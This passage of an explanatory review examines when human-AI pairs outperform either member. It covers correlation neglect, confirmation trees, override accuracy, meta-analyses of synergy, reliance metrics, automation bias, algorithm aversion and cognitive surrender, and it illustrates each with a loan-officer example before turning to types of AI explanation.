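ρ = [P(both wrong) − e₁e₂] / √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)],

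which is 0 in the first column and about 0.55 in the second.

When errors overlap this much, the officer's agreement adds almost no information to the model's answer. An officer who overlooks the overlap multiplies his own odds of being right (7 to 3) by the model's (4 to 1), gets 28 to 3, and believes the agreed answer is 90 per cent certain. The true odds are 66 to 16, or about 80 per cent. He is overconfident because he has counted the credit file twice, a mistake psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. It does not change the yes-or-no decision here, but it would matter if the bank let officers skip a second check whenever they were at least 85 per cent sure.

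Amin and colleagues work out when the mistake makes advice harmful. They start from an identity that holds for any way of misusing advice, provided that the measure of error is of a common kind such as squared error:

benefit of the advice = value of the new information in it − cost of using it badly.

If the second term is larger, the person would do better without the machine. To calculate both terms, they take a person who has to estimate a quantity, such as the plumber's income next year. The precision of a source is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what anyone would assume beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own evidence and τ_A that of the machine's. The overlap λ is the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Someone who ignores the overlap treats the total precision as T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, and her average squared error is

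1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The first term is the error she would make if the sources really were independent, and the second is the extra error caused by the overlap. The table applies the formulas to a case in which she already has two-thirds of the machine's evidence, with τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1.

| Machine's precision | Error of person alone | Error of machine alone | Error of pair, overlap ignored | Error of pair, overlap allowed for |
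|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

A weak machine makes her slightly worse, because she gives weight to evidence she has already used. A machine that matches her precision helps her enough to produce synergy, but if it is a little more precise than she is, her involvement does more harm than good. With these settings, synergy is possible only when the machine's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11. Even a weak machine would help her if she had less than half of its evidence, but no machine would produce synergy if she had more than three-quarters of it.

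In the last column, where she allows for the overlap, the pair always wins. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest interfaces that separate new information from what the person already knows, and machines that learn to predict what people miss. A bank could mark which of the items behind a score the officer has not yet seen. But the paper is theoretical and does not measure the overlap in any real workplace. It also assumes that people weigh their own evidence correctly, and the fact-checkers in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment did not. That experiment's method, in turn, assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the machine's stated probability. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption typically fails when the person and the machine share evidence.

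### A second person to break ties

Another way to use the disagreements is to show them to someone else. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a machine judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen either answer, decides. With two officers who are each right 70 per cent of the time, an 80 per cent model and independent errors, the tree's accuracy is

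0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826.

The three products cover the files on which the first officer and the model are both right, those on which the second officer correctly sides with the first, and those on which he correctly sides with the model. The tree is more accurate than the model because the second officer is right on 70 per cent of the disputed files, while the model is right on 63 per cent.

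The tree is in effect a majority vote of three in which the third member votes only if the first two disagree. It is more accurate than the model alone as long as two officers who agree are stronger evidence than the model. Their combined odds of being right are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, against the model's 4 to 1. If the model were right 85 per cent of the time, its odds would be 5.7 to 1 and the tree would be slightly less accurate, at 84.7 per cent. Overlapping errors also make the tree less accurate. In the second column of the earlier table, only 18 per cent of files go to the second officer. If he gets 70 per cent of them right, the tree's accuracy is 0.66 + 0.18 × 0.7, or 78.6 per cent, which is lower than the model's alone.

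Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements about skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and the risk that an offender would be arrested again. They simulated it by pairing people who had judged the same cases without a machine's help, and compared the results with those of people who had received the machine's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). It needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

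People who received advice mostly stuck to their first answer. When they were wrong and the machine was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas tiebreakers chose it 71 per cent of the time. But when the person was right and the machine was wrong, people with advice rejected the machine's answer 80 per cent of the time and tiebreakers only 47 per cent, because people working separately tended to make the same mistakes as the machine. The tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advice on cases that the machine got wrong, but more accurate overall because the machine was right on 77 per cent of cases.

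The same averages allow a rough comparison with the machine alone, which was right in about 77 per cent of cases. In 21 per cent of cases the machine was right and the first person disagreed with it, so the two agreed on the right answer in about 56 per cent. The tiebreaker chose correctly in about another 21 per cent, which brings the tree's accuracy to about 77 per cent, the same as the machine's. The tree is therefore clearly better than advice, but on average it probably produced little or no synergy, though it beat the machine in some datasets.

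Results also depended on who broke the tie. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of participants were 17 points more accurate with a strong tiebreaker than with advice, but 1 point less accurate with a weak one. A bank might therefore save its best officers for the disputed files. Unlike the people in the datasets, however, those officers would know that every file they received was in dispute, and this might change their judgements.

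### When it pays to overrule the machine

Many offices cannot afford a second reader, so one person sees the machine's answer and decides. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive the exact condition for synergy in this arrangement. Assume that an answer stands whenever the person and the machine agree on it. The final decision then differs from the machine's only where the person overrules it, so

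pair's accuracy − machine's accuracy = P(overrules it rightly) − P(overrules it wrongly).

The pair beats the machine only if more than half of these overrides are right. Likewise, it beats the person only if he is usually right when he gives way. In the 70/80 example with independent errors, the officer is right on 14 of every 38 disputed files, or 37 per cent. If he overruled the model at random, the pair would do worse than the model alone, so he has to choose his overrides well enough to raise that share above 50 per cent.

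The paper applies the condition to seven clinical datasets, in which clinicians first made a diagnosis, then saw the machine's, then decided. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
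| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three, where the clinicians were already slightly better than the machine. The largest gain came from the smallest dataset, which contained 288 decisions.

In the four failures, clinicians seem to have overruled the machine too readily and on the wrong occasions. In all four, they rejected correct advice more often than they took it. For example, when clinicians had misread a knee scan and the machine had read it correctly, they kept their wrong answer 238 times and changed it 46 times. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger machine discourages people from correcting it.

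To choose well, a person must know something about the particular case. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg that synergy is generally impossible for a rule that uses only the two members' overall accuracy. Even a perfect judge of advice cannot pick the right answer when both answers are wrong, so accuracy could reach only 94 per cent in the example with independent errors and 84 per cent in the one with overlapping errors.

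A tighter limit would account for how informative the members' confidence is. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a critical error correlation above which no rule based on answers and confidence can produce synergy. Higher correlation plausibly leaves less to gain, but a bank could not use the published formula because it is an approximation for members who do little better than guessing. For the 70/80 example, it gives a critical value of 1.53, although a correlation cannot exceed 1.

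### What the experiments add up to

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) has been the main summary of the evidence for several years. It reviews 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with machines that were not generative. On average, people working with a machine did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

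The averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the machine, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the machine was better, the pair did much worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both results using the same design on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the machine 73 and the pair 69. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the machine 73 and the pair 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

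Some of the split would appear even without that skill. Suppose people respond to opposing advice as they did on average in the ten datasets used to test the tree, adopting it 34 per cent of the time when it is right and rejecting it 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong. With independent errors, a 70 per cent officer with an 80 per cent model would then score

0.56 + 0.24 × 0.34 + 0.14 × 0.80 = 75.4 per cent,

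well below the model. If the officer is the one at 80 per cent and the model at 70, the same behaviour gives

0.56 + 0.14 × 0.34 + 0.24 × 0.80 = 80.0 per cent,

level with the officer. People who mostly keep their own answers end up near their own accuracy, which looks much better when theirs is the score to beat. This cannot account for a jump from 81 to 90 per cent, however, so in the bird task people must also have chosen well.

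The results also depended on the kind of task. Decisions between fixed options showed a loss (g = −0.27), while tasks such as writing or making images showed a gain (g = 0.19), though this was based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, so nearly all of the review's evidence is about machines advising people rather than other ways of combining judgements.

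The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the review's 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, and the difference was larger when the machine also explained its output. Neither average is clearly different from zero, and no study varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. In lending, feedback is also slow to arrive, since a loan can take years to default.

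### The automated review of generative AI

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI to do most of the work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes language-model agents that search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, repeating the process on a schedule as new studies appear. The release of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and hardly any of these studies were in the earlier review. The results are similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

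The second figure is based on far less evidence than the first, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers reduces the shortfall to −0.20. The margins of error for −0.35 and the earlier −0.23 overlap widely, so there is no good evidence that generative AI has made the shortfall worse. Both figures may also overstate the shortfall a little, because when a person and a machine are about equally good, chance helps to decide which scores higher in an experiment, and the pair is compared with that higher score.

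As before, AI helped people more when it was better than they were. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review could hardly test this because only three of its experiments were set up that way. Augmentation was also greater when the AI gave an explanation, whereas the 2024 review had found no effect of explanations. People recruited on crowdwork sites gained less than others. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each of these factors separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance or to other features of the same experiments.

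It is hard to know how far to trust a review that AI agents carried out. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, also checked 30 decisions per stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions to include or exclude a paper after reading it, and found no wrong figures in the 30 papers it checked for them. But if one paper in ten contained a wrong figure, a random sample of 30 would include none of those papers about 4 per cent of the time. And models from different companies may misread a paper in the same way. The smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing small studies went unpublished. Since the review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, many of the experiments probably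 used models well behind those of late 2026.

### Whether the pair should have to beat its better member

The two reviews treat synergy as the main test, although Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that synergy should not be the standard by itself. It lacks a developed theory of how the two judgements become one. People can establish it only once they know the true answers, so an officer cannot use it to decide a current case. It is also purely relative. An officer and a model that are each right 55 per cent of the time and reach 58 per cent together have achieved synergy, while a pair that reaches 93 per cent with a model that reaches 94 per cent alone has not, though any applicant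 would prefer the second pair. Synergy also ignores the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it.

Ferrario and colleagues would keep synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as whether its results hold up after a software update. This evidence would help outsiders, such as a refused applicant or a regulator, judge whether to accept the outcome. Turchi and colleagues would also assess whether anyone can trace who contributed what to a decision, a test that a pair could pass or fail regardless of its accuracy.

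The objection about cost can be quantified for the confirmation tree. For every 100 files, the tree in the 70/80 example needs 138 readings by officers and gets 2.6 more decisions right than the model alone, or about 53 readings for each extra right decision. One officer who sees the model's advice is right 75.4 per cent of the time. Compared with that officer, the tree needs 38 more readings and gets 7.2 more decisions right, or about five extra readings for each extra right decision. If the law requires an officer to take part in every decision, only the second comparison matters to the bank.

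## How people respond to a machine's advice

A loan officer who sees the model's advice and responds to it as people did in the confirmation-tree study decides 75.4 per cent of files correctly, while the model alone decides 80 per cent correctly. To do better, he would have to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice more often. Asking him how much he trusts the model would not show whether he does this.

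### Trust and reliance

Trust is the attitude that someone or something will help you achieve your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be let down. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing what people do. People can follow advice they distrust, as an officer with forty files waiting might. They can also trust an adviser in general but decide that a particular piece of advice is wrong, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025).

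People's trust in a system is only loosely related to whether they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust scale had a correlation of 0.425 with their tendency to follow the system's recommendations, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in that tendency. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Distrust led that person to check the advice rather than reject it, and someone who checks good advice may well follow it.

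Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the classifier. When people first answered wrongly and the classifier's advice was correct, those who saw the highlighted words adopted the advice 39 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for those who did not. The difference was only just statistically significant. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale.

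### Two ratios for one hundred files

To measure reliance, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before the advice appears and another one afterwards. They leave out cases in which the first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether a person who says the same thing twice relied on the machine or on herself. They calculate two ratios from the remaining cases:

relative AI reliance = times an initially wrong person adopts correct advice / times an initially wrong person receives correct advice

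relative self-reliance = times an initially right person resists wrong advice / times an initially right person receives wrong advice.

Suppose two loan officers, Ann and Ben, each judge the same 100 files. Each is right on 70 at first, the model is right on 80, and their errors are independent.

| First answer and advice | Files | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | Keeps all 56 | Keeps all 56 |
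| Officer wrong, model right | 24 | Adopts the advice on 18 | Adopts the advice on 13 |
| Officer right, model wrong | 14 | Resists the advice on 11 | Resists the advice on 6 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Keeps all 6 wrong answers | Keeps all 6 wrong answers |
| Correct final decisions | | 85 | 75 |

Ann's relative AI reliance is 18/24, or 75 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 11/14, or 79 per cent. Ben's are 54 and 43 per cent. Ann does better than the model because she corrects 11 of its mistakes and overturns 6 of its right answers. Ben corrects 6 and overturns 11, so he does worse than the model, though better than he did alone.

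Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for behaviour that produces synergy, as Ann's does. But if the bank bought a model that was right 90 per cent of the time and her ratios stayed the same, she would get about 89 files right, and her reliance would no longer count as appropriate. She would still be just as good at telling right advice from wrong, so the two ratios describe her behaviour better than the label does.

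In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw no highlighted words had a relative AI reliance of 30 per cent and a relative self-reliance of 72 per cent. As in the confirmation-tree study, they mostly kept their first answers. The reviews were unusual as a set, however, because the researchers had chosen them so that the classifier was wrong on half.

### The share of advice that people follow

Ann and Ben each end up agreeing with the model on 83 of the 100 files. A manager who tracked only that figure would think they used the model equally well.

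How often people follow a model's advice sets only wide limits on their accuracy. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time gives 20 wrong recommendations in 100. An officer who overrides 17 of the 100 gets 97 files right if all 17 recommendations were wrong, but 63 if all 17 were right. Schoeffer and colleagues derive such limits for any model that is better than chance. For example, someone who follows 70 per cent of the advice from a model that is right 70 per cent of the time may be right anywhere between 40 and 100 per cent of the time. An officer who overrides an 80 per cent model on more than 40 files in 100 can't be more accurate than the model, even if he catches all its mistakes, because he must also overturn more than 20 right answers.

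Accuracy alone can mislead too. If Ben accepted every recommendation without thinking, he would get 80 files right instead of 75, but he would no longer correct any of the model's mistakes. The two ratios show both changes. The ratios moved in opposite directions in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), where people whose explanations included examples adopted correct advice more often than people with feature-based explanations, but rejected wrong advice less often than people with no explanation.

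Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. About ten used the ratios above or similar ones, while about ten others counted every wrong decision that followed wrong advice, including cases where the person would have been wrong anyway. By this broader count, Ann over-relies on 9 of 20 wrong recommendations (45 per cent), compared with 3 of 14 (21 per cent) by Schemmer and colleagues' definition.

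The ratios can be calculated only if people give an answer before seeing the advice, but many workplaces show the advice together with the case. The ratios also require a correct answer for comparison. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that there may not be one when people ask a machine for personal or moral advice.

### Evidence of too much reliance and too little

In the classic demonstration of automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students using a simple flight simulator kept a target on course while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a highly but not perfectly reliable computer that announced events on the gauges and recommended what to do. When the computer failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When it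 recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges were always accurate and contradicted it. Psychologists call missing an unannounced event an error of omission and following wrong advice an error of commission. A loan officer would make an error of omission if he missed a forged bank statement because the software had not flagged it.

Sixteen years later, *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reported the opposite tendency. In most of its experiments, participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or their own. One task was to use application files to predict how well MBA students had done. In the first experiment, roughly two-thirds of participants who had not seen the model's forecasts and results chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of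 those who had. The model was more accurate than the participants, and people turned away from it even when they had watched it do better. They lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore then reported a preference for machines in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate and guessed again. Everyone saw the same estimate, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

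weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

People gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. If the officer first puts the plumber's income at £30,000 and receives an estimate of £40,000, he revises his figure to £34,500 with a weight of 0.45 and to £33,000 with a weight of 0.30. The advice was identical, so only the label can explain the difference. Goulas and colleagues (2026), in *PNAS Nexus*, also found that graders treated identical recommendations differently when they were labelled as AI.

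The radiologists mentioned earlier, who gave the machine too little weight, also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. This is the correlation neglect described in the previous section. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a machine's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. The two errors do not cancel out, because underweighting does most harm when the prediction adds new information, while double counting does most harm when the prediction adds nothing new.

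People may also give too much weight to agreement between the parts of a machine's advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with advice that combined a reading of the photographs with a reading of the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two readings agreed. Participants who could see that the readings agreed followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing that the readings disagreed did not change their behaviour. Following advice more when two sources agree is a reasonable habit, because agreement is usually some evidence, but the study was designed to make it uninformative. A bank creates a similar situation when it displays several scores built from the same credit file.

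### Why the findings differ

Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than one would expect from their names. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose the model if they had not seen it make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen their algorithm make any either. Logg and colleagues also compared an algorithm with other people, whereas participants in the aversion experiments usually chose between a model and their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues had people choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Even a person who gives the algorithm's estimate a weight of 0.45 stays closer to her own first guess. Someone can consistently think that an algorithm is better than strangers, that she is better than both, and that she shouldn't use a model again after it has just made an obvious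 mistake.

Expertise also affects how much weight people give a machine's advice. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts in their work, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. The radiologists also discounted the machine's advice, while the amateur fact-checkers described earlier gave it nearly the weight it deserved. Both groups of experts resisted the advice too much, although experts may have good reason to resist advice, since their own answers are more often worth keeping.

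Advice takes more effort to check in some tasks than in others. In the flight simulator, students had to shift their attention from the moving target to the gauges, and the computer could check the gauges for them. In the photograph task, people had already looked at all the evidence when the advice appeared. Automation bias is a failure to search for evidence, so it has less opportunity to occur once the search is over. The type of question may also matter. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, although Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms even in predictions of romantic attraction.

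Finally, the order of presentation may make people look more stubborn than they are. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who record an answer before seeing the advice may stick to it. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order, at least in part. The method may therefore partly explain the low rates at which people adopt correct advice in these experiments. None of the experiments above varied task, expertise, visible errors and order together, so we cannot tell which matters most.

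### Giving up "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required participants to give an answer. In practice, a loan officer can say he doesn't know enough and ask for more documents, and a doctor can order another test. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how people use that option when a language model offers an answer.

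In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave a question blank or say that they didn't know. Some had no AI, and the others could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers chose questions that the model would almost always get wrong. Participants queried the model live in the first experiment and saw its saved answers in the later ones. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

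| Experiment | Participants | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI available | Declined, no AI, money at stake | Declined, AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live answers on request | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: stored answers on request | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: money added, confidence measured | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the money at every question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
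| 4: answers appear automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with AI answered nearly every question, and most of their answers were wrong. Across the last three experiments, when no money was at stake, 27.5 per cent of responses were correct without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. Only the second experiment measured confidence, which was nevertheless higher with AI. It rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

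Money made people slightly more careful. In the third experiment, people offered money consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without it, and 16 per cent of their responses were correct, compared with 11. Under the payment rule, answering pays only if you are more likely than not to be right. People without AI had an expected loss of about 3 cents over the six questions. People with AI lost about 36 cents because three-quarters of their responses were wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often and that AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments. Where money did make people decline more often, the increase was similar with and without AI.

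The experiments did not record first answers, so they give only a rough upper limit on one of the two ratios. If both groups knew the films equally well, people with AI kept at most a third of the right answers they would otherwise have given (9.2/27.5). In the hotel-review experiment, where people answered before seeing any advice, the corresponding figure was 72 per cent. The tasks are very different, but we would expect this gap if recording a first answer protects people from bad advice.

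The participants may have been acting reasonably. They could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Someone who has found such tools reliable on ordinary questions, and who only vaguely remembers a film, has good reason to prefer the tool's answer to her own. People are also right to say "I don't know" less often once a reliable source has given them an answer. The experiments do establish that people did not notice when the source was unreliable, and that they could not tell from their own confidence that something was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested what happens when the advice is usually correct. The choice of model matters, because when they put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the rest. With one of those models,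 access to AI might well have made people more accurate.

### Cognitive surrender

Across three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered either alone or with a chatbot they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others.

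People who had access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without access when the chatbot was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it raised their confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for right answers and given feedback after each question. The effect was stronger among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability.

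Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, when a person adopts the machine's answer as her own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which she hands over a specific task but stays in charge of the problem, as when an officer adds up a column of figures with a calculator. The distinction is useful, but it depends on what a person is thinking, which the accuracy figures don't measure. Someone who carefully checked the chatbot's reasoning and missed the flaw would produce the same pattern as someone who copied the answer without reading the reasoning.

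The figures do allow a simple calculation about the value of access. If the chatbot is right with probability p, and the two effects stay the same whatever p is, people gain on average when

25p − 15(1 − p) > 0,

that is, when p is above 37.5 per cent. By this measure a chatbot could be wrong more often than right and still help, because people lost less from its wrong answers than they gained from its right ones. In the film experiments it was wrong nearly all the time, so there was almost nothing to gain.

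Shaw and Nave's participants kept using the chatbot even when feedback let them see that it made mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with algorithm aversion. One possible reason is that they could decide on each question whether to use it, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to choose either the model or a person for all the forecasts that counted. A single mistake is a stronger reason to reject a model for all those forecasts than to ignore a chatbot's next suggestion.

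Researchers can watch people work to find out whether they scrutinise an answer. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who did three tasks with a language model: a quiz, a summary of an article and a travel plan. They had planted plausible errors in the model's responses, and they measured over-reliance by how far those errors affected the final work. People who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted, while those who let more through tended to skip the first reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the model's text.

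These correlations come from a small, mostly young group who had instructions to use the model, so they don't show that slower reading would have prevented the errors. Some of the people who let errors through had hesitated over the model's response and asked it follow-up questions before accepting it. They weren't copying blindly, but they weren't checking properly either, because they took their doubts to the model that had made the error. A loan officer does much the same if he questions a low score and then looks for reassurance in a second score that the same vendor calculates from the same credit file.

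## What an explanation is and the types that systems give

A loan officer who doubts a low score could ask how the model arrived at it. Software can explain the score with, for example, a list of factors, a similar past case or a paragraph of prose. These explanations answer different questions, so they are not interchangeable.

### What people want when they ask why

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to describe how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another (the foil). Suppose a bank refuses a caterer a £15,000 loan for an oven. When she asks why, she may mean why she was refused when her neighbour got a loan, or why she was refused this year after being approved last year.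 Her debts may explain the first contrast but not the second, if she owed just as much last year. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's point that a contrast makes explaining easier, since the explainer needs to know only how the two cases differ, not every cause of the outcome. But people often leave the foil unstated, and a system that can't prompt them for it has to infer it.

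People also expect an explanation to include only some of the causes. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, give the example of a soggy piecrust. Someone might accept an explanation that mentions the baking method but would reject one that mentions the big bang. In the research they review, people find an explanation more satisfying when they think it helps them learn something useful.

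This selection is biased towards simple explanations. In four experiments, *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007) found that people assigned a higher prior probability to explanations with fewer causes, and needed disproportionate evidence to prefer a more complex one. This preference can be reasonable. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may favour one disease over two to explain a set of symptoms because they assume that diseases are rare. But Lombrozo also warns that preferring simple, broad explanations can lead to systematic errors.

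Miller adds that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. If the bank tells the caterer that 70 per cent of similar applicants default, she will still wonder why they do. Finally, explanation is social. The explainer fits the answer to what the other person already believes, and the two can go back and forth, which a printed list of factors doesn't allow. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, a program labels a picture as a spider rather than a beetle because the animal has eight legs. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and learns that the program classifies only arthropods.

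### What the explanation is for

Hafermalz and Huysman (2021), in *Please Explain*, argue that discussions of explainable AI largely leave out who will use the explanation. In a bank, different users need different explanations. A loan officer deciding one file needs to know whether anything in it was missed or misread when it was scored. The analyst who maintains the model needs to know how it behaves across thousands of files, so an explanation of one refusal is of little use to her.

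*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes that an explanation should help the applicant understand the decision, give her grounds for contesting it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. The manager has to justify the decision to a regulator or a court, so the reasons given must be good ones as well as the real ones. If the model marked the caterer down for her postcode, an accurate list of factors would explain the refusal without justifying it.

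### One refusal explained in six ways

A model small enough to compute by hand makes the types of explanation easy to compare. The model here uses only income and existing debts, and sorts applicants into four groups of equal size. The figures are predicted risks of default.

| | Debts of £10,000 or less | Debts above £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £30,000 or more | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Income below £30,000 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

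The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.35. The caterer earns £26,000 and owes £15,000, so her risk is 0.70 and the bank refuses her. It could explain its decision in any of the following ways.

| Type | What the caterer might read | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Compared with the average applicant, your debts added 25 points of risk and your income added 15. | Which inputs moved the score, and how far? |
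| Counterfactual | If you had owed £10,000, you would have got the loan. | What would have changed the decision? |
| Example-based | Of the three past borrowers most like you, two defaulted. | What happened to similar people? |
| Rule | We refuse applicants who earn less than £30,000 and owe more than £10,000. | When does the system decide this way? |
| Confidence figure | Your predicted risk of default is 70 per cent. | How sure is the system? |
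| Written rationale | Your borrowing is high for your income, which would leave little room if trade slowed. | Potentially, whatever the reader asks |

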